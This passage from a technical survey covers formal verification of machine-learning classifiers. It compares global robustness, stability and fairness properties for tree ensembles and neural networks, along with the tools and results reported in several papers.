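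| Rules trained for stability | 86.0% | 2.1% | stability |
| Rules trained for high confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% | stability, high confidence |
| Rules trained for redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% | stability, high confidence, redundancy |
| Rules trained for small neighbourhood | 83.9% | 2.5% | stability, small neighbourhood |
| Rules trained for all five | 81.6% | 2.4% | all five |

According to the paper's abstract, the five-property model has a 5.4% lower true positive rate and a 0.1% higher false positive rate than XGBoost. Both differences are in percentage points. Out of 1,000 spam accounts, XGBoost misses 130 and the five-property model misses 184, about 40% more.

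The properties may not cause the whole loss in accuracy. The five-property model went through only six rounds of adding a tree, compared with ten for XGBoost, and Chen and colleagues report that more rounds usually improve accuracy. The five-property model also has a higher AUC than the model trained for monotonicity alone (0.981 against 0.973), although it satisfies four more properties. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its training schedule, which left out certain features in the early rounds so that some properties held automatically.

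XGBoost's built-in constraints work better than the new method when monotonicity is the only property required. The new method is useful for the other properties, which no standard training option enforces.

Each model for detecting spam links was trained to satisfy a single property. These models found between 92.9% and 97.6% of the spam, with the high-confidence model finding the most, and their false-alarm rates were between 2.8% and 5.4%. XGBoost found 99.0% with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. A tree ensemble of the same size that used no low-cost features found only 79.9%, so limiting the influence of these features worked much better than deleting them.

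On the cryptojacking data, the model with all four specified properties found every malicious website in the test set, as XGBoost did. But its false-alarm rate was 3.2%, compared with 0.3% for XGBoost, so it wrongly flagged about 19 of roughly 600 harmless websites, while XGBoost flagged 2. A false-alarm rate that high could be a serious problem in a browser, since most websites people visit are harmless.

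### How much the properties protect

The strength of a guarantee depends on its constants. On the Twitter data, the stability property allows a change to one cheap feature to move the score by up to 8. A classifier can therefore satisfy the property and still let a spammer lower an account's score from 4 to −4, which reduces its predicted probability of being spam from 98% to 2%. Chen and colleagues also trained models with stricter limits. With a limit of 2, the true positive rate fell from 86.0% to 83.3% and the false positive rate rose from 2.1% to 2.9%.

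The high-confidence property is more useful because it protects the decision itself. The training program enforces it by limiting the drop in score to 3.89 for each counterexample. This limit may explain why both Twitter models trained for the property also satisfy stability. But the property protects only accounts that the model already rates at 98% or more, and the paper does not report how many spam accounts reach that level.

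On the cryptojacking data, the high-confidence property can hold without protecting anything. Stability means that changing any one of the seven features changes the score by at most 0.1. Two websites differ in at most seven features, so their scores differ by at most 0.7. Since the model labels some websites malicious and others harmless, all its scores must lie between −0.7 and 0.7. The logistic function then gives no website a probability above 67%, and the high-confidence property holds because no website reaches 98%.

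Features that depend on each other cause another problem. The high-confidence property for spam accounts covers changes to one easy-to-change feature at a time, but a user who tweets more usually raises both the total and the daily number of tweets. The redundancy property handles this better because it covers changes to a whole group of features. However, a spammer can still easily change features in two groups by tweeting more and rewriting the profile description.

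Monotonicity has a similar gap. The model uses the number of accounts a user follows, the number of followers, and the ratio of the two. If a user follows more accounts and the number of followers stays the same, the ratio rises. The property only compares users with equal ratios, so it does not cover this change, and the specification allows the higher ratio to lower the score. A specification could close this gap by letting the ratio change with the two counts.

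### Models trained for local versions

Chen and colleagues also trained neural networks with DL2, an earlier method that searches for violations near the training examples and adjusts the network to remove them. They trained 13 networks for the local version of a single property and found counterexamples to the global version for 11 of them.

It is unknown whether the other two networks satisfy their properties. One was trained for high confidence on the cryptojacking data and the other for stability on the spam accounts. Chen and colleagues tested the networks with a search that follows the gradient of the score, which can find violations but cannot prove that none exist. They also trained two networks for all the specified properties together, and each failed at least four of them globally.

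Local training did not produce the global guarantee, but this result does not show how easily a spammer could evade these networks. The paper does not give their local pass rates, and some counterexamples may be far from any real account. The comparison also mixes model types, since the globally verified models are lists of rules rather than neural networks.

### Computing cost

An ordinary XGBoost model took one minute to train. The verified models took a median of 25 minutes to train on the cryptojacking data, 29 hours on the spam accounts and three days on the spam links. Finding counterexamples took most of this time.

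Chen and colleagues used several shortcuts. For monotonicity and stability, the program needs to repair only the newest tree and can leave the earlier ones unchanged, because a sum of monotone trees is monotone and the trees' stability limits add up. For the high-confidence property, the first six of ten rounds use no low-cost features, so the trees from those rounds cannot break it.

The long running times also have a theoretical explanation. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that finding any input with a positive score is NP-complete for tree ensembles. Therefore, as with the questions that Audemard and colleagues studied, probably no efficient method works for every ensemble.

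The proof translates a logic puzzle into a tree ensemble. The puzzle has several conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and solving it means finding true/false values that satisfy all of them. Each condition becomes a tree that returns 1 if the condition is met. If there are three conditions, each tree returns −3 when its condition is not met. The total score is then 3 if all conditions are met, and at most −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 otherwise, so any input with a positive score solves the puzzle.

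Kantchelian and colleagues note that the ensembles people train in practice may be easier to analyse. Tools for ordinary ensembles are also improving. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) study whether small changes to some features can alter the class. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, they split this question into smaller problems and report that their tool scales well as ensembles grow.

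### Trees with widely spaced thresholds

Developers can also train models that are easy to check, an approach that Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues call verifiable learning in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023). They begin with forests in which each tree has one vote, and use an example of three trees that compare the same feature with 10, 12 and 17 to explain why checking such forests is difficult.

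Suppose a forest of three trees classifies an input with the value 11, and an attacker can change that value by up to 2. Lowering it to 10 makes the first tree vote for the wrong class, and raising it above 12 makes the second tree do so. No single value makes both trees vote wrongly, so at least two of the three always vote correctly. A program that checks each tree separately finds two vulnerable trees and wrongly reports that the forest is vulnerable. The separate checks in Silas can fail to prove a true property for the same reason.

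The conflict disappears if the thresholds are far enough apart. With thresholds of 12 and 17, no change of up to 2 in either direction can cross both. In a "large-spread" ensemble, thresholds for the same feature in different trees are always more than 2k apart, where k is the largest permitted change. Attacks on different trees then use different features and can be combined. The program finds the smallest change that fools each tree, and then checks whether the attacker can combine enough of these changes, within the permitted limit, to make a majority of the trees vote wrongly. For voting trees, this takes polynomial time for all the usual distance measures, so the running time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the forest.

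The method also reduces accuracy. On Webspam, a dataset with 350,000 examples, large-spread forests of voting trees reached only 85% accuracy at the largest change tested. Two years later, *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, extended the idea to boosted trees and raised accuracy to 97% with the same number of trees.

Boosted trees are harder to check because some affect the score more than others. An attacker may have to choose between one large effect and several cheaper, smaller ones. How hard this choice is depends on the distance measure:

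| Measure | What it limits | Checking large-spread boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the change to each feature separately | time proportional to the size of the model |
| L0 | the number of features changed | NP-hard |
| L1 | the sum of all changes | NP-hard |
| L2 | the straight-line distance | NP-hard |

Under L∞, changing one feature doesn't affect how much the others can change, so the program can take the worst reachable leaf in each tree. Under the other measures, the attacker has one budget for all the trees. Finding the worst attack is then a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Calzavara and colleagues solve it with a method that is fast when the budget is small, as it usually is when the attacker can change only a few features.

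The spacing condition did not reduce rounded accuracy for L∞ on Webspam or two image datasets. For L0 and L1, accuracy fell most on Webspam, from 99% to 96%. The condition is particularly restrictive for L0 because a feature can change to any value, so no spacing is wide enough and only one tree may use each feature.

The time savings were often large. For 500 clothing images, the new tool took 4 seconds for the largest L∞ change, while an existing tool took 3,448 seconds for an ordinary model of the same size. But on handwritten digits, the existing tool was as fast or faster. The condition also depends on k, so a developer who later wants to consider a stronger attacker may have to retrain the model.

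Calzavara and colleagues then used the two Twitter datasets to train separate models for stability, small neighbourhood and a stricter form of high confidence that limits how far the score can drop. Every test example passed, each check of a full test set took at most 12 seconds, and accuracy fell by at most two points. However, these checks were local, so they had the weakness that Chen and colleagues had pointed out. The stability check also covered only one low-cost feature per dataset, such as the daily number of tweets.

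Calzavara and colleagues leave global properties to future work. A global check of stability may need little extra effort, because only one tree in their model can use the feature. The difference between that tree's highest and lowest leaf values limits the feature's effect for every possible account. If this difference is at most 8, the model satisfies the global property.

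## Global robustness of neural networks

Local robustness protects one given input at a time. A developer who wants protection for inputs that no test set contains might try to require the same thing of every input in the domain. With ε as the largest permitted change to each feature, the requirement would read:

for every x and x′ in D: if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i, then f(x) = f(x′)

On an ordinary domain of continuous features, the only classifiers that satisfy this are those that give every input the same class.

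### Why the local property cannot hold everywhere

Boetius and Leue (2023) note this problem for neural networks in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, but the proof works for any classifier. It assumes that D is convex, so the straight line between any two inputs in D also lies in D. This is the case when each feature can take any value within a fixed range. Suppose the classifier assigns inputs a and b to different classes.

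1. Divide the line from a to b into n equal steps, short enough that no feature changes by more than ε in a single step. Call the points z₀ = a, z₁, z₂ and so on, up to zₙ = b.
2. If the property held, neighbouring points would have the same class, so f(z₀) = f(z₁), f(z₁) = f(z₂), and so on to the end.
3. Then f(a) would equal f(b), which contradicts the assumption. At least one pair of neighbours must therefore have different classes, and that pair is a counterexample.

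For example, suppose a model approves loans for incomes above 50 and the permitted change ε is 2. If income rises from 40 to 60 in steps of 1, the decision changes between 50 and 51, so the model is not globally robust. A smaller ε requires smaller steps, but one of them still crosses the threshold.

The proof fails if the domain has gaps wider than ε, because the class can change across a gap. Categorical features create such gaps, since no value lies between owning a home and renting one. A classifier can therefore satisfy the fairness property of Calzavara and colleagues, which compares two people who differ only in sex, and still use both classes. If the two people may also differ slightly in income, the problem returns, because a walk can alternate between men and women while the income gradually rises.

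### Leaving room for a boundary

Boetius and Leue describe two ways to weaken global robustness. One limits how much the network's output values may change between close inputs, as in the small-neighbourhood property that Chen and colleagues used for spam detectors. Small changes can add up over a long series of close inputs, so the class can still change. The other adds a class that means "not robust here". Two close inputs must have the same class unless at least one of them is in this added class, which can fill a strip between the ordinary classes.

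Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, took another idea from Chen and colleagues and required stability only where the network is confident. A neural network usually computes one value z for each class, and a function called softmax turns these values into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

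The network chooses the class with the largest p, and this largest value is its confidence, conf(x). For a threshold κ, the property is:

for every x and x′ in D: if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i and conf(x) > κ, then f(x) = f(x′)

Categorical features must be equal. For fairness, the condition changes so that the sensitive feature differs and all others stay close.

The property allows a boundary between classes as long as the network's confidence is low everywhere within ε of it. In effect, this limits how quickly confidence can rise as an input moves away from the boundary.

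### Comparing two copies of the network

To check the property, Athavale and colleagues join two copies of the network, one for x and one for x′. For each class, the solver Marabou searches for a pair of close inputs where the first copy predicts that class with confidence above κ and the second predicts a different class.

Marabou works with functions made of straight pieces, which suits networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Softmax is curved, so the researchers approximate it, partly with 35 straight segments. With n classes, the approximation can understate the confidence by up to (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², plus a small error from the segments. The main term is 0 for two classes, about 0.17 for three and about 0.33 for five.

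To prove the property for confidence above 0.999 in a three-class network, the solver therefore has to search down to a confidence of about 0.828. If it finds no pair, the property holds. If it finds one, the researchers run the original network on it to get the real confidence.

Boetius and Leue propose a more general method for two-input properties. They add a small network that generates the pairs to compare and another that returns a number of at least 0 exactly when the outputs satisfy the property. This produces a single large network with an ordinary one-input property that existing tools can check. They report no experiments.

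Their definition of monotonicity also shows how easily a specification can go wrong. It compares any two inputs where one feature is at least as large in one input as in the other, but omits the condition that all other features are equal. If that feature has the same value in both inputs, the formula applies in both directions and forces the outputs to be equal, so only a network that ignores every other feature could satisfy it.

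### Results for small networks

Athavale and colleagues trained four networks of up to 50 neurons. The German credit network had counterexamples to robustness at thresholds below 0.7. Above 0.75, the solver proved the network robust, even for the largest changes tested. However, the network was only 71% accurate, and calling every applicant a good risk would be about 70% accurate.

The networks for the Adult census data, law-school data and COMPAS, a dataset on the risk that defendants will reoffend, were robust at all confidence thresholds above 0.5. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that passes at a threshold just above 0.5 either becomes confident very slowly or hardly ever changes its class when continuous features change. In a two-class network, such as those for the census and law-school data, confidence is always above 0.5 except in an exact tie. The accuracies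 of 77% for the census data and 94% for the law-school data do not show which explanation applies.

On fairness, the German credit network passed for gender and age at a threshold of 0.5, each within 12 seconds. The coding errors in this dataset make it doubtful that the gender result applies to real men and women. The COMPAS network failed for gender at the same threshold. For ethnicity, its verdict depended on the threshold:

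- up to 0.969, it fails, because the solver found a counterexample with that confidence
- from 0.969 to 0.999, the verdict is unknown
- above 0.999, it holds, which took almost three hours to prove

### Requiring confidence on both sides

In June 2026, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, argued that the 2024 definition is too strict. In their example, a network classifies a picture as a dog with 95% confidence, and a change to a few pixels turns this into a cat with 60% confidence. The 2024 definition counts this pair as a violation. But if the system rejects every answer with less than 80% confidence, nobody would act on the second answer. They therefore proposed a symmetric definition:

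for every x and x′ in D: if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i, conf(x) > κ and conf(x′) > κ, then f(x) = f(x′)

The low-confidence strip now needs to be only ε wide in total, rather than ε on each side of the boundary. The definition is also equivalent to the one with an extra class, if that class contains every input with confidence at most κ.

Whether the 2024 definition is too strict depends on what happens to uncertain answers. The symmetric definition makes sense for a system that passes them to a person. But suppose a spam filter blocks every account it labels as spam and lets all others through. If a small change turns "spam" with 98% confidence into "legitimate" with 60%, the spammer gets through. The symmetric definition allows this change, while the 2024 definition rules it out. Even when people review uncertain cases, an attacker could use small changes to overload the reviewers.

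### Checking larger networks

The 2026 paper also introduces a faster tool, TwoSafe. For every unit in the network, it calculates a range that is certain to contain all possible values, but the range may be too wide. For example, take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and this output:

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The output is never above 2, but the tool's method gives a range from 0 to 3 because it has to approximate the second ReLU unit, whose input can be positive or negative.

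Subtracting the ranges of the two copies would combine the errors of both, so TwoSafe also tracks the difference between the copies through every layer. If both copies of this small network receive the same input, subtracting their ranges at the second unit gives a possible difference between −1 and 1, while tracking the difference gives exactly 0.

To check robustness, which requires two different inputs, TwoSafe starts from a shared point and lets each input move up to ε/2 away from it. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, restricting the shared point to between 0.05 and 0.95 covers every permitted pair and no others. When the ranges are too wide to determine whether the property holds, the tool splits the set of pairs and checks each part. The parts overlap slightly because splitting the input range without overlap would miss pairs with one input on each side of the split.

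According to Athavale and colleagues, earlier checks of confidence-based robustness had reached only 15 ReLU units. (The 2024 paper's figure of 50 neurons may include inputs and outputs.) They tested TwoSafe on three larger networks:

- a particle classifier for the CERN research centre, with 16 inputs and two layers of 40 ReLU units
- ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, with 5 inputs and six layers of 50 units
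- a network that recognises human activities from wearable sensors, with 561 inputs and 500 units

The table shows some of the results, with a time limit of two hours. "Unknown" means that the tool ran out of time or memory.

| Network | ε | κ | 2024 definition | Symmetric definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.7 | unknown | unknown |
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.8 | unknown | holds (58 s) |
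| Particles | 0.001 | 0.9 | holds (0.7 s) | holds (38 s) |
| Aircraft | 0.001 | 0.6 | unknown | holds (6,914 s) |
| Aircraft | 0.001 | 0.7 | holds (6,742 s) | holds (6,355 s) |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.6 | unknown | fails (11 s) |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.8 | unknown | unknown |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.9 | unknown | holds (11 s) |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.99 | holds (2.5 s) | holds (7 s) |

One of the unknown verdicts can be resolved, because any pair of inputs that violates the symmetric definition also violates the 2024 definition at the same threshold. The activity network therefore fails both definitions at 0.6.

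No network in these tests passed the symmetric definition and definitely failed the older one. Whenever only the symmetric check succeeded, the result for the older definition was unknown, and Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limits could explain this. The results show that the symmetric property is sometimes easier to prove, but not that the older one wrongly rejects these networks.

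The permitted changes are also small. The activity features range from −1 to 1, so a change of 0.01 is 1/200 of the range, although all 561 features may change at once.

The number of units in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. TwoSafe did not need to split the problem for any property it proved of the activity network. The aircraft network is smaller, but its symmetric check needed between 2,838 splits at a threshold of 0.99 and 168,798 at 0.6. Only the activity network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which helps with other kinds of verification and may have helped here.

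The 2024 tool ran out of memory on the activity network. For the particle network, it reported several counterexamples that the researchers inspected and found to be false. The tool produced them because its softmax approximation was too rough with five classes.

### Splitting on the difference between copies

A branch-and-bound method from August 2026 goes back to limiting the change in the output. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, require that a chosen output value move by at most δ:

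for every x and x′ in D: if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i, then |z(x) − z(x′)| ≤ δ

If the property holds for every value that enters the softmax, it can also keep the predicted class from changing, because the leading class can lose at most 2δ of its lead over any other class. With δ = 1, no prediction with a confidence above about 88% can change its class, since that confidence requires a lead of more than 2. The network then also satisfies the 2024 definition at that confidence threshold.

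Their tool, SABRE, first runs an existing program, RaVeN, which calculates a range for the difference between the two copies. If the range is too wide, SABRE picks a unit and splits the problem into two cases, depending on which copy has the larger input to that unit. It estimates which split will narrow the final range most. Earlier methods split on whether a unit's input is positive or negative in one of the copies.

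Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons. The table shows how many problems each method settled within the time limit. The last two columns count only problems that RaVeN could not settle. For splitting on single copies, the table gives the better of two variants.

| Network | Problems | RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting on single copies |
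|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN and SABRE together settled 319 problems, or 39%. More time would not necessarily settle the rest, because SABRE still approximates the ReLU units after a split. On the photographs, SABRE did worse than the older kind of splitting, mainly when the two inputs could differ by only one brightness level out of 256. In that case, SABRE settled 5 more problems, while each of the other variants settled 16 more. With a difference of three levels, SABRE was ahead by 8 to 4.

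The figure of 9,518 neurons is not comparable with TwoSafe's 500 because the input domains are very different. For images, Fukuda and colleagues allow each pixel to differ by at most 2 to 12 brightness levels from one chosen picture. The check compares all close pairs within this small box, so both inputs vary, but it does not cover pictures outside it. Only the aircraft problems use the operating ranges of a whole system.

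### Same classes, different verdicts

A network with a single input x can show how much a verdict on robustness can depend on the definition. Athavale and colleagues use one that assigns the value x to class A and 0 to class B, so it predicts A when x is positive. Its confidence exceeds 75% when x is above 1.10 or below −1.10.

Let ε be 1.5 and κ be 0.75. The network predicts A with just over 75% confidence at x = 1.1 and B with 60% confidence at x = −0.4. This pair violates the 2024 definition. The symmetric definition holds because confident inputs of different classes are at least 2.2 apart.

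The verdict also changes if someone multiplies the network's output values by a constant. Suppose x ranges from −2 to 2:

| Values for A and B | Inputs with confidence above 75% | 2024 definition | Symmetric definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 and 0 | none | holds | holds |
| x and 0 | above 1.10 or below −1.10 | fails | holds |
| 2x and 0 | above 0.55 or below −0.55 | fails | fails |

All three networks agree on the class of every input, so they have the same accuracy on any test set. A developer could therefore turn "fails" into "holds" by rescaling a network, without changing any of its decisions. This can also happen without any intent to cheat, because such rescaling, called temperature scaling, is a standard way to correct a network's confidence.

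### Passes that cover nothing

The network with x/2 passes because its confidence never rises above 73%. No input meets the property's condition, so none can violate it, and the property is vacuously true. Chen and colleagues' cryptojacking model had the same problem, because its scores could never reach the required confidence.

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues looked for this problem by testing the centre points of the sets that their tool analysed. For every network except the aircraft one, they found inputs that the network classified with enough confidence. The proofs for the aircraft network, including the one that took 6,914 seconds, may therefore cover no inputs. They also consider only narrow ranges for three of the network's five inputs, so they cover at most part of the aircraft's possible situations.

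The symmetric property holds automatically if a network is only ever confident about one class, because two confident inputs can then never have different classes. Finding one confident input does not rule this out, so a useful additional check would be to use the solver to look for a confident input of each class.

A higher threshold makes proofs easier partly because fewer inputs remain to check. TwoSafe took 6,742 seconds to prove that the aircraft network met the 2024 definition at a threshold of 0.7, but 182 seconds at 0.99. A developer who reports the highest threshold because it gave a quick proof may be reporting the weakest guarantee. The lowest threshold at which the property holds is more informative. In the 2024 work, a binary search found this threshold for German credit in 45 seconds.

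### Confidently wrong networks

Both definitions use confidence to determine which predictions must be robust. In a well-calibrated network, confidence matches accuracy. For example, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Athavale and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that a network with low confidence can satisfy the definitions vacuously, but regarded this as a calibration problem for a separate field of research. They added that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway.

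Overconfidence has the opposite effect. The property then covers more predictions, so it is harder to satisfy. If the network still passes, its confident errors are stable too. A network that had learned the asthma pattern from the pneumonia records could confidently rate asthmatic patients as low-risk, and robustness would only guarantee that slightly different patients get the same wrong answer. Gisolfi's port-screening study treated such stable errors as a fault.

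Good calibration does not fully solve this problem, because developers measure it on test examples, while a global property also covers inputs far from any data. In the one-input network with values x and 0, confidence depends only on the distance from the boundary. At x = 10, it is above 99.99% even if the training data contained no similar examples.

A confidence condition is easiest to defend when the system also refuses to answer whenever its confidence is below κ. Lowering all the confidence values to pass the check would then visibly increase the number of refusals. For inputs whose correct class experts already know, a rule can name the class without mentioning confidence, as Kumar's rule for deep groundwater does.

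## Counting violations instead of returning yes or no

A yes-or-no fairness check fails both a model whose decision can change with age in 8% of its input space and one where it can change in only 0.04%. Zhao and colleagues trained models of both kinds for their study of quantitative verification, which measures how much of a domain violates a property. A developer deciding which model to repair first needs that percentage more than the yes-or-no result.

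### Timeouts and defensible counterexamples

A check that times out gives no answer, which can make a pass rate hard to interpret. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues checked the local robustness of networks that recognise handwritten digits. For the deepest network and the larger of two permitted changes, the verifier proved robustness for 102 of 840 images, found counterexamples for 507 and timed out on 231. The true pass rate could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 40%.

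In some counterexamples, the network's new label is also defensible. One began as a 0 that already looked a little like a 6. After a small change, the network labelled it 6, and many people would agree. Afzal and colleagues call a counterexample a false positive if a domain expert would accept the new label. An expert may accept several labels for an ambiguous image.

Other networks, rather than a panel of experts, judged the images. For digits, a label was defensible if at least three of nine networks chose it. For small photographs, four of 13 had to agree. By these standards, 190 of 3,320 digit counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 photograph counterexamples (3.4%) were defensible. The paper reports 6.9% and 1.95%, but these figures match only the first network in each group.

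The researchers then inspected the counterexamples for one digit network themselves and judged 79 of 695 (11.4%) defensible. The paper gives 12.86%, which does not match its counts. The nine networks had recognised only 35 of these 79, so they were a poor substitute for human judgement. For one photograph network, the researchers judged 35 of 615 counterexamples (5.7%) defensible.

A defensible counterexample does not mean that the network is robust on that image, because the verifier reports only one violation and there may be a worse one. The researchers repeated the check for the digit network, allowing any label that the nine networks accepted for the original image. The number of images with a counterexample fell only from 695 to 682, while the number with a genuine error rose from 616 to 660, so defensible counterexamples had often hidden real errors. This result weakens the paper's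 conclusion that standard robustness checks prevent people from certifying networks that experts would trust.

### The unfair share of the input space

Zhao and colleagues measure fairness as a share of all inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold κ:

fair share = 1 − (size of the confident region where the class can change) / (size of the whole confident region)

An input's class can change if changing the sensitive feature, along with changes of up to ε in the other features, reverses it. "Size" means volume, or the number of combinations for discrete features. Every possible input has the same weight, however rare it is in practice.

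A tree ensemble divides its domain into boxes, and the method uses these boxes. In the paper's small loan example, three trees have three, four and two leaves, which allows 24 combinations of one leaf per tree. One combination covers people with incomes from 300 to 600, ages below 50 and either of two race codes. Everyone in this box gets the score 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.72 = 2.27, which corresponds to a confidence of 91%.

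The program, BoxQTE, works as follows:

1. An SMT solver finds a box with enough confidence.
2. The solver searches for another box with the opposite class that people in the original box can reach through a permitted change.
3. The program calculates which part of the original box can reach the other one. If the original box covers incomes from 30 to 50, the other starts at 52 and income may change by up to 5, this part covers incomes from 47 to 50.
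4. The program repeats the search until it finds no more reachable boxes of the opposite class. It combines the parts so that overlaps count only once, adds their size to the unfair total and moves on to the next confident box.

Users can stop the program early and still get proven bounds on the fair share. Suppose the input space has a size of 100, and the program has excluded 20 for low confidence and found 54 fair and 6 unfair, leaving 20 unchecked. The fair share is at least 54/80 = 67.5%, if the rest is all confident and unfair, and at most 74/80 = 92.5%, if the rest is all confident and fair. When nothing is left to check, both bounds equal the exact share.

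Checking the largest boxes first narrows the gap between the bounds sooner. In one run, the gap was 1.4 percentage points after 250 seconds, compared with 60.5 points without this ordering.

Zhao and colleagues tested XGBoost models with 50 trees, each at most three questions deep. BoxQTE found the exact share in all 25 settings without a confidence threshold, in 131 seconds on average. Three versions of an older approach, adapted from neural networks, finished between 5 and 9 of the 25 within ten minutes. Some of the results, with changes only to the sensitive feature, were:

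| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Share of inputs where the class can change |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | age | 8.17% |
| German credit | sex | 2.19% |
| COMPAS | sex | 1.46% |
| Adult census | age | 0.36% |
| German credit | age | 0.04% |
| Adult census | sex | 0% |
| Adult census | race | 0% |

The two zeros took less than 0.1 seconds each, perhaps because those trees contain no questions about sex or race.

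Even 0.04% of an input space can contain very many cases. For age in the German credit data, BoxQTE took 32 seconds to measure the unfair region and produce 999,987 counterexamples from it. Four testing tools each found between 12 and 1,930 in an hour.

These percentages measure shares of the input space, not shares of people, so the 8% of the bank's input space could contain half its customers or none. The method will also scale poorly to larger models, because the number of boxes typically grows exponentially. On the law-school data, two fairness checks with small changes to other features already took more than nine minutes.

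### Feature sensitivity, from one pair to a count

Violations also differ in severity. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, illustrate this with two trees that recommend television shows. For one viewer, raising feature f₃ from 14 to 17 moves the score from −1.1 to 0.7 and the probability of a recommendation from 25% to 67%. For another, raising f₁ from 6 to 8 moves the score from 10.1 to −9.9 and the probability from near certainty to almost zero. Both changes reverse the class, but the change in f₁ is much more alarming.

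Their check therefore includes a margin p. A model is sensitive to a feature if:

for some x and x′ that differ only in that feature: probability(x) ≥ 0.5 + p and probability(x′) ≤ 0.5 − p

Both examples count as violations at p = 0.15, but only the change in f₁ does at p = 0.2. A developer could repeat the check with larger margins to find out how severe the worst violation is, but would not learn how many inputs it affects.

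Ahmad and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete even for a single feature, with trees only three questions deep. Their proof, like the earlier one by Kantchelian and colleagues, turns a logic puzzle into a tree ensemble. It adds one variable that must be true in any solution. Changing this variable can reverse the class only if the rest of the puzzle has a solution, so a fast sensitivity check would also be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

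The SensPB tool translates the trees into sums of true-or-false variables and rounds the leaf values so that it cannot miss a violation. A "pass" therefore proves that there are no violations, but a reported counterexample may fall slightly short of the margin. With 100 trees and p = 0.15, the scores should be at least 0.62 from zero, but rounding can reduce this to 0.52, which still puts the pair in opposite classes.

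SensPB took seconds on most of the test models, which had between 4 and 200 trees. But for 100 trees of depth eight, the time ranged from 130 seconds for one feature to more than the one-hour limit for another.

Naik and colleagues count the regions in which a model is sensitive. Their example has two features, f₀ and f₁, each divided into three ranges by two thresholds, which gives nine regions. A region counts as sensitive if moving f₀ alone across one threshold changes the score by more than 80. When f₁ is below 2, moving f₀ across 3 changes the score from 70 to −15, a difference of 85. The two regions on either side of this threshold, with f₁ below 2, are the only sensitive ones, so the result is 2 out of 9.

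Each region counts once, whatever its size. If both features range from 0 to 10, the two sensitive regions cover 8% of the area but make up 22% of the regions. Unlike the measure used by Ahmad and colleagues, this one requires only that the score change by a chosen amount, not that it cross the decision threshold. In the main experiments, the sensitive feature could cross only one of its thresholds. A jump in age from 25 to 60 might cross several, so a count of zero would not rule out a large effect.

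The tool, XCount, takes one pair of ranges for the sensitive feature at a time and finds the regions where the score changes enough. The same region can appear for several pairs, so adding the counts would overstate the total. To avoid this, XCount keeps a random sample of regions. Before it samples the next pair's regions, it removes any of them already in the sample. If the sample becomes too large, XCount discards about half of it and halves the sampling rate. If 5,000 regions remain at a rate of 1 in 1,024, the estimate is 5.12 million.

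Naik and colleagues proved how reliable the estimate is. With C as the true count, Ĉ as the estimate, and ε and δ chosen by the user:

with probability at least 1 − δ: (1 − ε)C ≤ Ĉ ≤ (1 + ε)C

The paper gives the example of a regulator that permits sensitivity in at most 1% of the input space. With ε and δ both at 0.1, as in the experiments, a bank could accept a model with an estimate of up to 0.9% and reject one with an estimate above 1.1%, each with at least 90% confidence. Estimates in between would be inconclusive. The limit also counts regions of the input space, and 1% of regions could contain far more or far less than 1% of applicants.

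XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within 30 minutes each, while the best alternative, an exact counter, solved 721. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems that had more than 400 thresholds. Where an exact count was available, 99% of XCount's estimates were within 10% of it.

The researchers also used the counts to compare models trained on census data with different penalties for complexity. Stronger penalties tended to reduce the number of sensitive regions but hardly affected predictive performance. For each comparison, they divided the input space using the combined thresholds of all the models, so the counts are comparable between models, unlike Gisolfi's counts of unfair regions.

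### Weighting inputs by probability

Volumes and region counts do not depend on how often an input occurs. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, add a probability distribution over the inputs to the specification. With P as the precondition and Q as the postcondition, the requirement becomes:

the probability that Q(f(x)) is true, given that P(x) is true, is at least k

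Weighted model integration divides the domain into pieces in which every logical condition is either true throughout or false throughout. It then integrates the probability density over each piece of interest and adds up the results.

The loan model is simple enough to do this by hand. Suppose a program draws one debt and two incomes at random to test whether more income ever hurts. Whether the debt is at least 20 and whether each income is at least 50 are three conditions that divide the possible inputs into eight pieces. Monotonicity fails in the two pieces where the debt is at least 20 and the incomes are on opposite sides of 50.

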